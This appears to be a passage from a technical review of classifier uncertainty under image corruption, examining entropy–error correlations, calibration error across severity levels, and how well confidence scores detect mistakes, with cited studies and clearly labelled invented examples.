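Corruption benchmarks grade damage in five levels of severity, whereas many natural changes have no such grading. Entropy and error both tend to rise with severity, so their correlation over all conditions may be high even if entropy is useless for comparing different corruptions at the same severity.

This invented example covers three corruption types and three severities. Each entry gives average entropy in nats, then the error rate.

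| | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.4, 25% | 0.9, 45% | 1.4, 65% |
| Blur | 0.5, 20% | 1.0, 40% | 1.5, 60% |
| Low contrast | 0.6, 15% | 1.1, 35% | 1.6, 55% |
| Average | 0.5, 20% | 1.0, 40% | 1.5, 60% |

Across all nine conditions, the correlation between entropy and error is 0.90. But within each severity it is −1, because noise has the lowest entropy and the highest error, while low contrast has the opposite.

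The covariance between entropy H and error E splits exactly into two parts. With the same number of corruption types at each severity s:

Cov(H, E) = Cov(H̄ₛ, Ēₛ) + average over s of Covₛ(H, E)

H̄ₛ and Ēₛ are the averages at severity s. The first part of the covariance compares severities, and the second compares corruption types within a severity. In the example, the first is 6.67 and the second is −0.33, for a total of 6.33 (in nats times percentage points). The variances split in the same way, into 0.167 between severities and 0.007 within them for entropy, and 266.7 and 16.7 for error. Dividing the total covariance by the square root of the product of the total variances gives a correlation of 6.33 / √(0.173 × 283.3) = 0.90. The reversed relation within severities hardly affects this result, because so little of the variance is within severities.

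The pooled figure is correct, but it combines two questions. Someone monitoring one camera as its lens gets dirtier needs entropy to rise as that type of corruption gets worse. Someone deciding whether to repair a noisy camera or a low-contrast one first needs entropy to rank different types of corruption correctly. In the example, entropy would work perfectly for the first person but would lead the second to repair the wrong camera first whenever the severities were equal.

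Results on natural shifts are consistent with the idea that differences in severity may inflate R² somewhat on corruption benchmarks. On PACS, which has no severity levels and tests networks on a visual style they haven't trained on, Xie and colleagues found an R² for entropy of 0.624 for a ResNet-18, 0.061 for a ResNet-50 and 0.629 for a wider ResNet. PACS differs from the corruption benchmarks in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of severity.

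### The correlation at a fixed severity

The direct remedy is to subtract the average for each severity from both entropy and error, then correlate what remains. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao, 2026) did this with a measure called drift in place of entropy. Drift is how far corruption moves the signals inside a vision transformer from those produced by the clean image, divided by the typical size of the clean signals and averaged over layers and images. Drift can't replace entropy for monitoring because it requires the clean version of every image, but the same analysis can be applied to entropy.

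| | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation over all 75 conditions | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Range over the five severities, taken separately | 0.59–0.71 | 0.52–0.69 |
| Correlation after subtracting severity averages | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 95% interval for the line above | 0.39–0.83 | 0.19–0.77 |
| Rank correlation over all 75 conditions | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Rank correlation controlled for severity | 0.67 | 0.69 |

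On ImageNet-C, drift accounts for 61% of the variance in error when all conditions are pooled, but only 28% of the variance that remains after controlling for severity. The relation persists after this control on both datasets, and the share of variance explained drops much less on CIFAR-100-C.

The intervals are also wide because the 75 conditions aren't independent observations. Gaussian noise at severity 3, for example, closely resembles Gaussian noise at severity 4. Sabour and colleagues therefore resampled whole corruption types, keeping each type's five severities together, so their interval is based on 15 units. The textbook formula for 75 independent points would give an interval of about 0.34 to 0.68 for the ImageNet-C correlation of 0.53, which is much too narrow. Sabour and colleagues also shuffled complete drift profiles between corruption types and found that a relation this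 strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The comparison tables for entropy and confidence use only 15 to 19 corruption types (six for the 3D set), so small differences between their correlations deserve little weight.

Corruptions at the same severity level can differ in how much they change an image. As the pixel measurements in the first section showed, JPEG compression at severity 5 can alter an image less than Gaussian noise at severity 1. Some of the correlation that remains within a severity level may therefore come from stronger corruptions raising both drift and error.

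None of the entropy correlations in the four comparison papers' tables controls for severity. Deng and colleagues used all 19 corruption types at severity 2 alone in one 2023 experiment, but they ran it to study unequal class sizes, and it doesn't provide a severity-controlled correlation for entropy.

Even so, a high enough pooled R² limits how weak the relation within severities can be. Let w be the share of the variance in error that lies within severities, and r the correlation after subtracting severity averages. The scatter around the pooled line includes all the scatter within severities, so

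r² ≥ 1 − (1 − R²) / w

If w is a quarter, a pooled R² of 0.96 means r must be about 0.92 or higher. An R² of 0.65 guarantees nothing about r, which could even be negative. In the invented example, w is only 6%, so the pooled correlation could be 0.90 even though the relation was perfectly reversed.

The papers with entropy correlations don't report w, but it is unlikely to be very small on ImageNet-C. At severity 5, error rates for the unadapted transformer that Sabour and colleagues used ranged from 22.4% for brightness to 67.4% for contrast. Entropy therefore probably ranks different corruptions by error well, even at equal severity, for networks with an R² near 0.96 on that benchmark. The pooled figures don't show whether this holds for Swin, for ConvNeXt in the 2025 study, or for the networks on TinyImageNet-C.

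The same transformer also shows signs of a misordering: at severity 5, its average confidence was probably lower under fog than under Gaussian noise, although fog caused fewer errors. Under fog it got 65.7% of images right, but its ECE was 48.1%. Overconfidence alone can't produce a gap that large when only 34.3% of the answers are wrong, so the network must have been underconfident on many images. Under noise its error rate was 43.3%, but its ECE was only 12.9%. The effect of fog resembles that of the low-contrast distortion in the two-cluster illustration, which raised entropy without adding errors.

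## Calibration as severity rises

A classifier's average entropy can track its error rate closely across 75 conditions without giving the correct error rate for any of them. Calibration is a stricter test. The studies below measure it by expected calibration error (ECE). An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average.

Averaged over corruption types, accuracy usually falls faster than confidence as corruption gets stronger. Expected calibration error (ECE) rises if the classifier was well calibrated or overconfident on clean images, but can fall if it was underconfident. Researchers found the increase years before they found the decrease because the early studies used older networks.

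### The first large comparison

Ovadia and colleagues tested a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, each under 80 conditions (16 corruption types at five severities). Expected calibration error (ECE) grew with severity on both datasets. They also tested several ways of making the networks' confidence more trustworthy. Temperature scaling used a temperature fitted on clean validation images. Dropout switched off random parts of the network and averaged 128 predictions for each image. The ensembles averaged the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting points.

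The table gives the quartiles of ECE over all 80 conditions. The upper quartile is the value that a quarter of the conditions exceed.

| | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
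| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling reduced ECE on both image datasets, but by a smaller percentage where calibration was worst. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the lower quartile of ECE by 61% and the upper quartile by 38%. On ImageNet the reductions were 46% and 21%. It made calibration worse on a dataset of online advertisements, where Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by randomly replacing categories in the input. All three quartiles of ECE rose, with the median going from 0.097 to 0.113.

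A temperature fitted on clean images corrects the network's overconfidence on those images. Corruption increases the overconfidence, and the fixed temperature does not correct for the increase. In the two-cluster illustration, the classifier needed no correction on clean data but needed a temperature of 4 under noise.

Ensembles had the lowest upper quartile on both datasets. Part of the reason is mathematical. If member m of an ensemble of M networks gives class k the probability pₘₖ, then

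maxₖ (1/M) Σₘ pₘₖ ≤ (1/M) Σₘ maxₖ pₘₖ

The left side is the ensemble's confidence, and the right side is the average confidence of its members. They are equal only if all members share a top class. If one network gives "frog" 90% and "truck" 10%, and another gives the reverse, each has a confidence of 0.9, but averaging their predictions gives a confidence of 0.5. Separately trained networks probably disagree more on badly corrupted images than on clean ones, so averaging lowers confidence most where the networks are most overconfident.

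Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single CIFAR-10 network and found no improvement in calibration under medium or strong corruption, so the size of an ensemble doesn't explain its benefit. Most of that benefit came from the first five members. Restricting dropout to the last layer, which takes much less computation than applying it throughout, gave an upper quartile of 0.292 on CIFAR-10, no better than the uncorrected network.

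### ECE at each severity

The quartiles over all 80 conditions mix the severities. The next table shows each severity separately for three networks trained on ImageNet, averaged over the corruption types in ImageNet-C. Two networks used the standard loss, and the third used supervised contrastive training, which first teaches a network to give images of the same class similar internal features.

| | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
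|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard: accuracy | 78.2% | 65.1% | 55.0% | 47.6% | 35.9% | 25.4% |
| ResNet-50, standard: ECE | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.072 | 0.098 |
| ResNet-200, standard: accuracy | 80.8% | 72.9% | 65.3% | 60.6% | 52.0% | 43.1% |
| ResNet-200, standard: ECE | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.052 |
| ResNet-200, contrastive: accuracy | 81.4% | 73.3% | 66.2% | 61.8% | 54.0% | 45.7% |
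| ResNet-200, contrastive: ECE | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.061 | 0.071 | 0.086 | 0.103 |

The ResNet-50's ECE dips slightly to 0.032 at severity 2, then rises to 0.098 at severity 5. A network that starts a little underconfident and becomes overconfident would produce such a dip, but ECE doesn't show whether confidence is above or below accuracy.

Confidence still falls with accuracy as severity rises, though it may not fall as far. Between clean images and severity 5, the ResNet-50's average confidence fell by at least 39 percentage points, while its accuracy fell by 53. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than ECE, so it was at least 74.3% on clean images and at most 35.2% at severity 5.

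The contrastive ResNet-200 is slightly more accurate than the other ResNet-200 at every severity, but its ECE at severity 5 is twice as high. Networks with the same design and nearly the same accuracy can therefore lose calibration at very different rates, depending on how they were trained.

### Newer designs lose calibration more slowly

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families. As in the earlier work, ECE generally rose with severity on ImageNet-C. It rose more slowly for vision transformers and for MLP-Mixer, a design that uses neither convolutions nor the attention mechanism of transformers. This was true before and after temperature scaling on clean images. For some families, calibration worsened so slowly that Minderer and colleagues thought the loss of accuracy would matter more in practice.

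Within most model families, larger models had slightly higher ECE on clean images, but their calibration worsened less as severity rose. The amount of pretraining made little difference on clean images. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of BiT, a family of ResNets, pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the smaller of two networks had an ECE of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. They suspected that network design mattered more, but didn't isolate which feature was responsible.

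Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that good calibration on clean images usually didn't carry over to shifted data. The 2021 study found instead that the model families with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet kept their lead on several natural shifts. The 2019 study compared ways of correcting or training one network design, whereas the 2021 study compared designs. A temperature can be tuned closely to clean images without making the network more robust, so the network's ECE on clean images is then a poor guide to its calibration on shifted ones.

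ECE itself can create a false trend. In a bin with few images, the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by chance, and ECE counts the difference as miscalibration. For a version of ECE that squares the gaps, Minderer and colleagues show that the expected excess in a bin of nᵢ images is

(1/nᵢ) · (Var[A] + Var[C] − 2 Cov[A, C])

Here C is confidence, and A is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Var[A] is largest when half the predictions are right, so this excess tends to grow as corruption lowers accuracy from 80% towards 50%, even if calibration stays the same.

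The size of the effect depends on the number of images per bin. A perfectly calibrated classifier that is about 50% confident in every prediction would have a measured ECE of about 0.008 with 2,667 images per bin, 0.02 with 400, and 0.14 with eight. Those bin sizes correspond to 15, 100 and 5,000 bins in the data of Minderer and colleagues. Among their BiT networks, the more accurate ones appeared better or worse calibrated depending on the choice of bins. Small differences in ECE between studies with different bins therefore mean little, but chance can't produce an increase from 0.06 to 0.16 with bins of ordinary size.

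### Networks that start underconfident

EfficientNets trained with Noisy Student, a method in which a network learns partly from labels predicted by another network, were already an exception in 2021. They tended to be underconfident on clean images, and their ECE fell as severity rose. After temperature scaling on clean images, their ECE rose with severity, as it did for the other families.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found the same reversal in several widely used newer networks. They compared three older models (a ResNet-50, a ViT and a Swin transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt and the transformers EVA and BEiT). They tested the models on 95 sets from ImageNet-C, covering 19 corruption types at five severities. ECE rose steadily with severity for the older models and fell for the newer ones.

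On clean images, ConvNeXt was more accurate than ViT (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a much higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). The newer models were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. Corruption lowered accuracy more than confidence, which reduced or eliminated this underconfidence. EVA and BEiT became well calibrated or slightly overconfident, while ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe corruption. The older models were already overconfident on clean images and became extremely overconfident as corruption increased.

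Confidence thus fell more slowly than accuracy in both groups, and ECE rose or fell depending on whether the models were initially overconfident or underconfident. Hekler and colleagues also found that the gap between confidence and accuracy changed less in the newer models than in the older ones, an advantage that doesn't depend on the initial gap.

On clean images, temperature scaling worked very well for the newer models. It lowered ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016, compared with 0.038 to 0.021 for ViT. Under strong corruption, it could make calibration worse. It raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5, relative to the unscaled model.

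An invented two-class example shows how this happens. Suppose that, on clean images, predictions with confidence 0.8 are right 90% of the time. Odds of 4 to 1 should then be 9 to 1, and the temperature that achieves this is

T = ln 4 / ln 9 ≈ 0.63

Dividing the logits by a number below 1 corrects a classifier's underconfidence by raising its confidence, for example from 0.8 to 0.9. Suppose that, under strong corruption, predictions with an original confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The uncorrected classifier is calibrated on these predictions, but the corrected one is overconfident by 10 points because the correction removed the underconfidence that had offset the effect of the corruption.

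More flexible corrections had the same problem. Hekler and colleagues also tried isotonic regression and splines, which fit a curve from confidence to accuracy instead of a single temperature. Both were better than temperature scaling on clean ImageNet images, but their advantage shrank as severity rose. For ViT at severity 5, temperature scaling was better than either. For EVA at severities 4 and 5, every method they tried was worse than no correction.

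Despite these failures, the newer models still had lower ECE than the older ones after correction, even under severe shifts. Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with a simple correction such as temperature scaling. However, correction raised ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

The decline in ECE also didn't appear on a different task. The same researchers fine-tuned ConvNeXt, BEiT, ViT and a ResNet to classify skin lesions into seven types, then corrupted the test images in 15 ways. ECE rose along with the error rate for all four. They conclude that the pattern on ImageNet comes from training, especially extensive pretraining on similar images, rather than from the networks' design. The experiment makes it unlikely that design alone explains the pattern, but it doesn't identify the cause, because the images, the number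 of classes and the training procedure all changed at once.

This conflicts less than it seems to with the 2021 study's emphasis on design, because Minderer and colleagues used temperature scaling to remove each model's general tendency towards overconfidence or underconfidence before comparing families. That tendency makes ECE fall with severity in the newer models. Training could determine a model's initial overconfidence or underconfidence, while design could influence how quickly calibration deteriorates from there.

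### Falling ECE and less informative entropy

ECE can be lower at severity 5 even when entropy is no better at identifying mistakes. Another hypothetical classifier divides its predictions equally between a more confident group and a less confident one. The less confident group has higher entropy in each condition.

| | Clean | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| More confident half | confidence 0.90, 100% right | confidence 0.65, 65% right |
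| Less confident half | confidence 0.70, 80% right | confidence 0.55, 55% right |
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Average confidence | 80% | 60% |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.55 |

On clean images, both the lower-entropy and higher-entropy groups are underconfident by 10 points. Under severe corruption, accuracy falls by 30 points and average confidence by only 20, so ECE falls to zero. But the higher-entropy group, which contained all the mistakes on clean images, now contains only 56% of them. The AUROC for detecting errors from entropy falls from 0.78 to 0.55, close to the chance level of 0.5.

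Better calibration is useful to someone who knows that the images are severely corrupted, because they can take average confidence as an estimate of accuracy. Without that knowledge, a confidence of 0.70 is hard to interpret, since it can also correspond to 80% accuracy, as it does on clean images. A low ECE at one severity also doesn't establish that the classifier responds correctly to corruption in general. It may only mean that the initial underconfidence was about large enough to offset the effect of corruption at that severity.

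Training can create this effect deliberately through label smoothing, which replaces a training label of 100% for the correct class with a slightly lower number and spreads the rest over all classes. This discourages extreme confidence. On ImageNet-C, smoothing mainly changes the severity at which a network is best calibrated, so the best amount of smoothing depends on the severity. After temperature scaling on clean images removes the general bias, networks trained without smoothing have the lowest ECE at every severity.

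### Natural shifts

Real changes in images don't come with severity levels, and methods that work on artificial corruption may fail on them. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied such changes by training 420 models on eight tasks. The tasks included identifying animals photographed in new locations, reading mammograms from different scanners and detecting tumours in tissue stained by different procedures.

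Ensembles also improved calibration under these shifts, whatever other correction was in use. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks, such as CLIP, were considerably better calibrated than models trained from scratch. In a further test, this improvement came from pretraining and not from the larger size of the pretrained models. The 2021 finding that more pretraining data barely changed ECE is compatible with this, since that study compared different amounts of pretraining and measured ECE on clean images. Ensembles of pretrained models gave the best results overall.

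Among models with no correction after training, those trained with both label smoothing and a second penalty on overconfident predictions were usually the best calibrated under shift. Neither technique alone was as consistent. When models were trained from scratch, the combination had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks. On two of the tasks, its ECE was about half that of ordinary training.

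Roschewitz and colleagues also improved temperature scaling by adding unrelated photographs of textures to the data used to fit the temperature. They added about one photograph for every ten images in the ordinary validation set. The photographs helped even with medical images, which they don't resemble. For single models, this change did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data.

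These gains often came with worse calibration on unshifted images, probably because pictures with no correct class push the temperature towards lower confidence on all images. Lower confidence helps when a shift would otherwise make the model overconfident, but makes it underconfident when there is no shift. Ensembles already have lower confidence because their members disagree, and adding the texture pictures often worsened their calibration under shift as well. Applying ordinary temperature scaling to each member before averaging worked better for ensembles.

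### Different corruption types at the same severity

Calibration error can vary widely between corruption types, which an average over them does not show. Sabour and colleagues (2026) measured ECE for each type at severity 5, using 15 bins. For an unadapted ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C, ECE ranged from 2.7 percentage points for motion blur to 48.1 for fog, with a mean of 11.5 and a median of 7.5.

The table below shows half of the corruption types, plus one extra. The last column gives the lowest and highest average confidence compatible with each pair of figures.

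| Corruption at severity 5 | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 77.6% | 9.0 | 69–87% |
| Fog | 65.7% | 48.1 | 18–86% |
| Frost | 62.5% | 21.0 | 42–83% |
| Shot noise | 56.8% | 7.5 | 49–64% |
| Gaussian noise | 56.7% | 12.9 | 44–70% |
| Motion blur | 53.1% | 2.7 | 50–56% |
| Glass blur | 35.6% | 5.0 | 31–41% |
| Contrast | 32.6% | 20.5 | 12–53% |

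For some corruption types, these ranges are narrow enough to show that confidence follows accuracy at a fixed severity. Like accuracy, average confidence must be highest under brightness, lower under motion blur and lower still under glass blur. For contrast, the range is so wide that the network could be badly overconfident or badly underconfident.

Error rate and ECE are only weakly correlated across the 15 corruption types (about −0.13, or 0.14 without fog). Even Gaussian and shot noise, which look alike and reduce accuracy almost equally, have quite different ECEs. ECE therefore rises with severity only on average, and the rise doesn't predict which of two equally severe corruptions will have the larger calibration gap.

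Fog is the one type for which ECE exceeds the error rate, so, as noted earlier, overconfidence alone can't explain it. To find out how much underconfidence there must be, split ECE into the part O from overconfident bins and the part U from underconfident ones:

ECE = O + U

In an overconfident bin, confidence can't exceed 100%, so the gap can't be larger than the bin's error rate. Adding up these bins, O can't exceed the error rate over all images. Under fog this is 100 − 65.7 = 34.3%. Hence

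U ≥ 48.1 − 34.3 = 13.8 points

At least 13.8 points of the ECE, and probably much more, must come from predictions that are right more often than their confidence implies. O would reach its limit of 34.3 points only if the network made every mistake with 100% confidence. If every bin is underconfident, average confidence is 48.1 points below the accuracy of 65.7%, or 17.6%.

Small networks can also be underconfident under corruption, not just large, recent ones like those in the 2025 comparison. Sabour and colleagues also tested an unadapted ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10-C. Under brightness at severity 5, it made only 4.5% errors but had an ECE of 14.3 points, so by the same arithmetic at least 9.8 points came from underconfidence. Its ECE was higher than its error rate under snow, fog and elastic transformation too.

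Fog doesn't cause a large calibration gap in every network. A ViT-B/16 trained for CIFAR-100 had an ECE of only 5.4 points under fog at severity 5, and its ECE was highest under glass blur (19.1), shot noise (18.2) and Gaussian noise (16.8). CLIP's ECE under fog on ImageNet-C was 1.7 points. Over all 15 corruption types, CLIP was right only 25.7% of the time, compared with 55.5% for the ordinary ViT-B/16, yet its mean ECE was 4.1 points, about a third of the ordinary ViT-B/16's. One network's calibration gap is thus a poor guide to another's, even under the same corruption at the same severity.

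## Telling right from wrong predictions at a given severity

A system that passes doubtful images to a person has to decide about each image separately. Corruption can badly weaken entropy's ability to separate right predictions from wrong ones. The severity at which low entropy stops indicating a correct prediction depends on the network, the type of corruption, and how often low-entropy predictions must be correct.

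### Possible breaking points

Suppose a system accepts every prediction whose entropy is below a fixed cut-off. Its trust in low entropy could fail in several ways:

- **Missed target:** the share of accepted predictions that are right falls below a level chosen in advance, such as 90%.
- **Mostly wrong:** that share falls below one half, so an accepted prediction is more likely wrong than right.
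- **Lost ranking:** AUROC falls to about 0.5, so a wrong prediction is no more likely than a right one to have high entropy.
- **Reversed ranking:** AUROC falls below 0.5, so wrong predictions tend to have lower entropy than right ones.

These failures can occur separately. Let a be the classifier's accuracy and e its error rate. If the cut-off accepts a share v of the right predictions and a share u of the wrong ones, then

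odds that an accepted prediction is right = (a / e) · (v / u)

The first factor depends only on how often the classifier is right. The second, which I call the acceptance ratio, depends on how well entropy separates right from wrong predictions. Suppose right predictions are always four times as likely to be accepted as wrong ones. At 10% error, 97% of accepted predictions are right. That share falls to 80% at 50% error, 50% at 80% error, and 23% at 93% error. Above 80% error, most accepted predictions are therefore wrong, even though entropy separates right from wrong as well as before.

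Conversely, if a classifier is 95% accurate and gives every image the same low entropy, 95% of its accepted predictions are right, but the AUROC of its entropy is 0.5.

### Ranking when most predictions are wrong

*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* compares four scores for detecting mistakes: entropy, confidence, the margin between the two largest logits, and the energy score, −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ). It applies all 15 corruption types to 1,000 ImageNet photographs at severities 1, 3 and 5, which gives 45,000 predictions from one ResNet-50. The error rate ranges from 24.7% for brightness at severity 1 to 93.0% for impulse noise at severity 5.

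The study reports how many comparisons had a consistent winner, but it doesn't report which score won each one or give an AUROC for each severity. Its results therefore can't show whether ranking approaches chance, but they do show that the choice of score doesn't depend on the corruption in most comparisons. With the corruptions grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital, the same score won in all four groups in 15 of 18 comparisons. All 15 results held on a separate set of images, for every possible mix of the four groups.

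The clearest exception came at severity 5, between the margin and the energy score. For some mix of the 15 corruption types, the score that was ahead on the first set of images trailed by at least 0.05 on the second. This is possibly because the energy score depends on the overall level of the logits, while the other three scores depend only on differences between them. Logits of 5 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 15 and 11, but the energy scores are −5.02 and −15.02. A corruption that adds the same amount to all the logits of an image, but a different amount for each image, could change how the energy score ranks the images without changing the other three scores.

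Very high error rates also make AUROC hard to measure. The second set contained 342 photographs, so at 93% error only about 24 predictions would be right, and an uninformative score could easily have a measured AUROC anywhere between 0.38 and 0.62. With all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, that range would shrink to about 0.49 to 0.51.

Numerical rounding can also lower AUROC. Jaeger and colleagues found that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounded a vision transformer's confidence to exactly 1 for 82% of its predictions on clean CIFAR-10 images, which left those predictions tied. AUROC was 0.859, compared with 0.949 in 64-bit arithmetic, although the network and its answers were the same. Rounding should affect entropy less, because 32-bit arithmetic can still represent the tiny probabilities of the other classes.

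### Alternatives to softmax confidence

If confidence and entropy rank predictions poorly, a different score might do better. Jaeger and colleagues tested this on six datasets, with changes that included corruption, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and entirely new classes. None of the published alternatives they tested beat plain softmax confidence across the whole range of changes. Some did better on entirely new classes, where every answer is wrong by definition.

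The table gives AURC on CIFAR-100 for some of the methods, with the figures for corrupted images averaged over the five severities. Lower AURC is better. ConfidNet adds a part to the network that learns to predict the probability of the correct class. Dropout here averages 50 predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off.

| Network | Score | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
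| Convolutional | Confidence | 0.070 | 0.289 |
| Convolutional | Entropy | 0.077 | 0.308 |
| Convolutional | Confidence with dropout | 0.067 | 0.269 |
| Convolutional | Entropy with dropout | 0.072 | 0.273 |
| Convolutional | ConfidNet | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| Convolutional | Largest logit | 0.088 | 0.312 |
| Vision transformer | Confidence | 0.014 | 0.069 |
| Vision transformer | Entropy | 0.014 | 0.069 |
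| Vision transformer | Distance from training features | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Entropy was slightly worse than confidence for the convolutional network and about equal for the transformer. The finding that no method beats softmax confidence holds only if softmax confidence includes the version with dropout. On corrupted CIFAR-10, ConfidNet scored 0.089 (lower is better), which beat plain confidence (0.093) but not confidence with dropout (0.081).

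The convolutional network's AURC is about four times as high on corrupted images as on clean ones. This doesn't establish that confidence ranks corrupted predictions worse, because AURC rises with the error rate even if the ranking is perfect. A perfect ranking accepts all the right predictions before any wrong one, and for a large dataset its AURC is

e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e)

An uninformative ranking has an AURC equal to the overall error rate e, since every accepted group has that same error rate. The AURC of 0.289 on corrupted images could come from an uninformative ranking at an error rate of 29%, a perfect ranking at 66%, or anything in between.

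Excess AURC subtracts the value for perfect ranking, but it still depends on accuracy. For example, suppose that any cut-off accepting a share v of a hypothetical classifier's right predictions also accepts a share v⁴ of its wrong ones. Its AUROC would be 0.8 at every error rate, but its excess AURC would vary with the error rate.

| Error rate | 10% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURC, perfect ranking | 0.005 | 0.153 | 0.478 | 0.800 |
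| AURC, this classifier | 0.029 | 0.253 | 0.589 | 0.864 |
| AURC, no ranking | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.950 |
| Excess AURC, this classifier | 0.024 | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.064 |

Excess AURC more than quadruples as error rises from 10% to 80%, then falls again, and neither shift is due to a change in AUROC. Near 100% error, so few predictions are right that even a perfect ranking could barely improve on a random one.

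### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) measured excess AURC by severity for 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven from ordinary photographs, and one used random filters. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained a linear classifier on top of each. They tested these classifiers on four datasets of aerial and satellite images, with artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five severities that the researchers defined themselves.

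Averaged over the encoders and datasets, excess AURC under cloud rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at severity 3 and 0.201 at severity 5, while accuracy fell from 84% to 34% and then 15%. Some of the increase in excess AURC would have occurred even if the ranking had been just as good, but not all of it, since excess AURC never gets much above 0.11 in the invented classifier.

Excess AURC can be roughly converted to AUROC by replacing the exponent 4 in the invented classifier with the number that reproduces the measured excess AURC at the measured accuracy. The cloud figures then correspond to AUROCs of about 0.80 on clean images, 0.70 at severity 3 and 0.64 at severity 5. For motion blur at severity 5, where accuracy was 47% and excess AURC was 0.148, the AUROC is about 0.74. These values are approximate because they assume a particular shape for the ranking curve and use averages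 over very different encoders and datasets. They suggest that ranking became much worse under heavy cloud but stayed above chance on average.

Under sensor noise, excess AURC fell again beyond severity 2. Lehmann and colleagues attribute this to the collapse in accuracy, to 15% at severity 3 and 8% at severity 5, rather than to a recovery in ranking. The last column of the invented example has the same pattern.

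They also measured how much accuracy improves if a system rejects the least confident 10% of predictions. The gain shrank towards zero as severity rose, and they conclude that abstaining can't remove confident mistakes. Here too, low accuracy accounts for part of the result. If accuracy, a, is below 90%, the gain is largest when all the rejected predictions are wrong, which raises accuracy by a/9, from a to a/0.9. This maximum is 9.3 percentage points at 84% accuracy but only 1.7 at 15% and 0.9 at 8%.

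Low accuracy can't explain a negative gain, though. The gain fell slightly below zero for three encoders under sensor noise (OLMo-Base, TerraMind and DOFA-Base) and for the random filters under cloud. In those cases, the predictions a system would have rejected were right a little more often than the ones it would have kept.

The same study ranks the encoders by accuracy and by excess AURC. On clean images, the more accurate encoders usually had lower excess AURC. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was about 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. Under cloud and sensor noise, τ fell as low as −0.53, so the more accurate encoders tended to have higher excess AURC, which is worse. Under motion blur, the two rankings stayed fairly similar.

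This result compares models, so it doesn't show that entropy reverses its ranking of individual images. A reversal between models could occur even if they all had the same AUROC. On the right side of the invented table, the classifier with 80% error has a higher excess AURC than the one with 95% error. Many of the encoders had error rates in that range under heavy cloud and noise.

### A direct measurement under Gaussian noise

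In *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026) used AUROC to measure how well a model's confidence in its answer predicted whether the answer was right, before and after image corruption. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that takes images and text as input, on 765 multiple-choice questions about photographs of real-world scenes.

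The AUROC for telling right from wrong predictions was 0.684 on clean photographs (95% interval 0.645 to 0.720) and fell to 0.588 (0.549 to 0.628) under Gaussian noise at severity 5. With this number of questions, an uninformative score would usually have an AUROC between 0.460 and 0.541, so confidence was still slightly informative under noise, but much less so than on clean images.

The invented classifier, with its exponent adjusted to match these AUROCs, shows roughly what the drop means in practice. On clean images the model answered 65.6% of the questions correctly, and keeping only the more confident half of its answers would raise accuracy to about 78%. Under noise it answered 50.8% correctly, and keeping the more confident half would raise accuracy to only about 57%.

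Even without corruption, this model's confidence was a weak signal of whether its answers were right, whereas Jaeger and colleagues reported AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95 on clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. The result may not carry over to ordinary classifiers, because they assign images to a fixed list of classes, while this model chose among answers that changed with every question. The result also covers only one corruption at one severity, so it doesn't show at what severity the decline begins.

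### How often low-entropy predictions are right

AUROC averages over all pairs of right and wrong predictions, so someone who acts only on the most certain predictions also needs to know how many of those are right.

If confidence is perfectly calibrated at every severity, a confidence cut-off guarantees a minimum accuracy. For example, at least 90% of predictions with confidence above 0.9 are right, however severe the corruption. Stronger corruption only reduces the number of predictions above the cut-off. If their accuracy falls below the minimum, the model must be overconfident on some of them.

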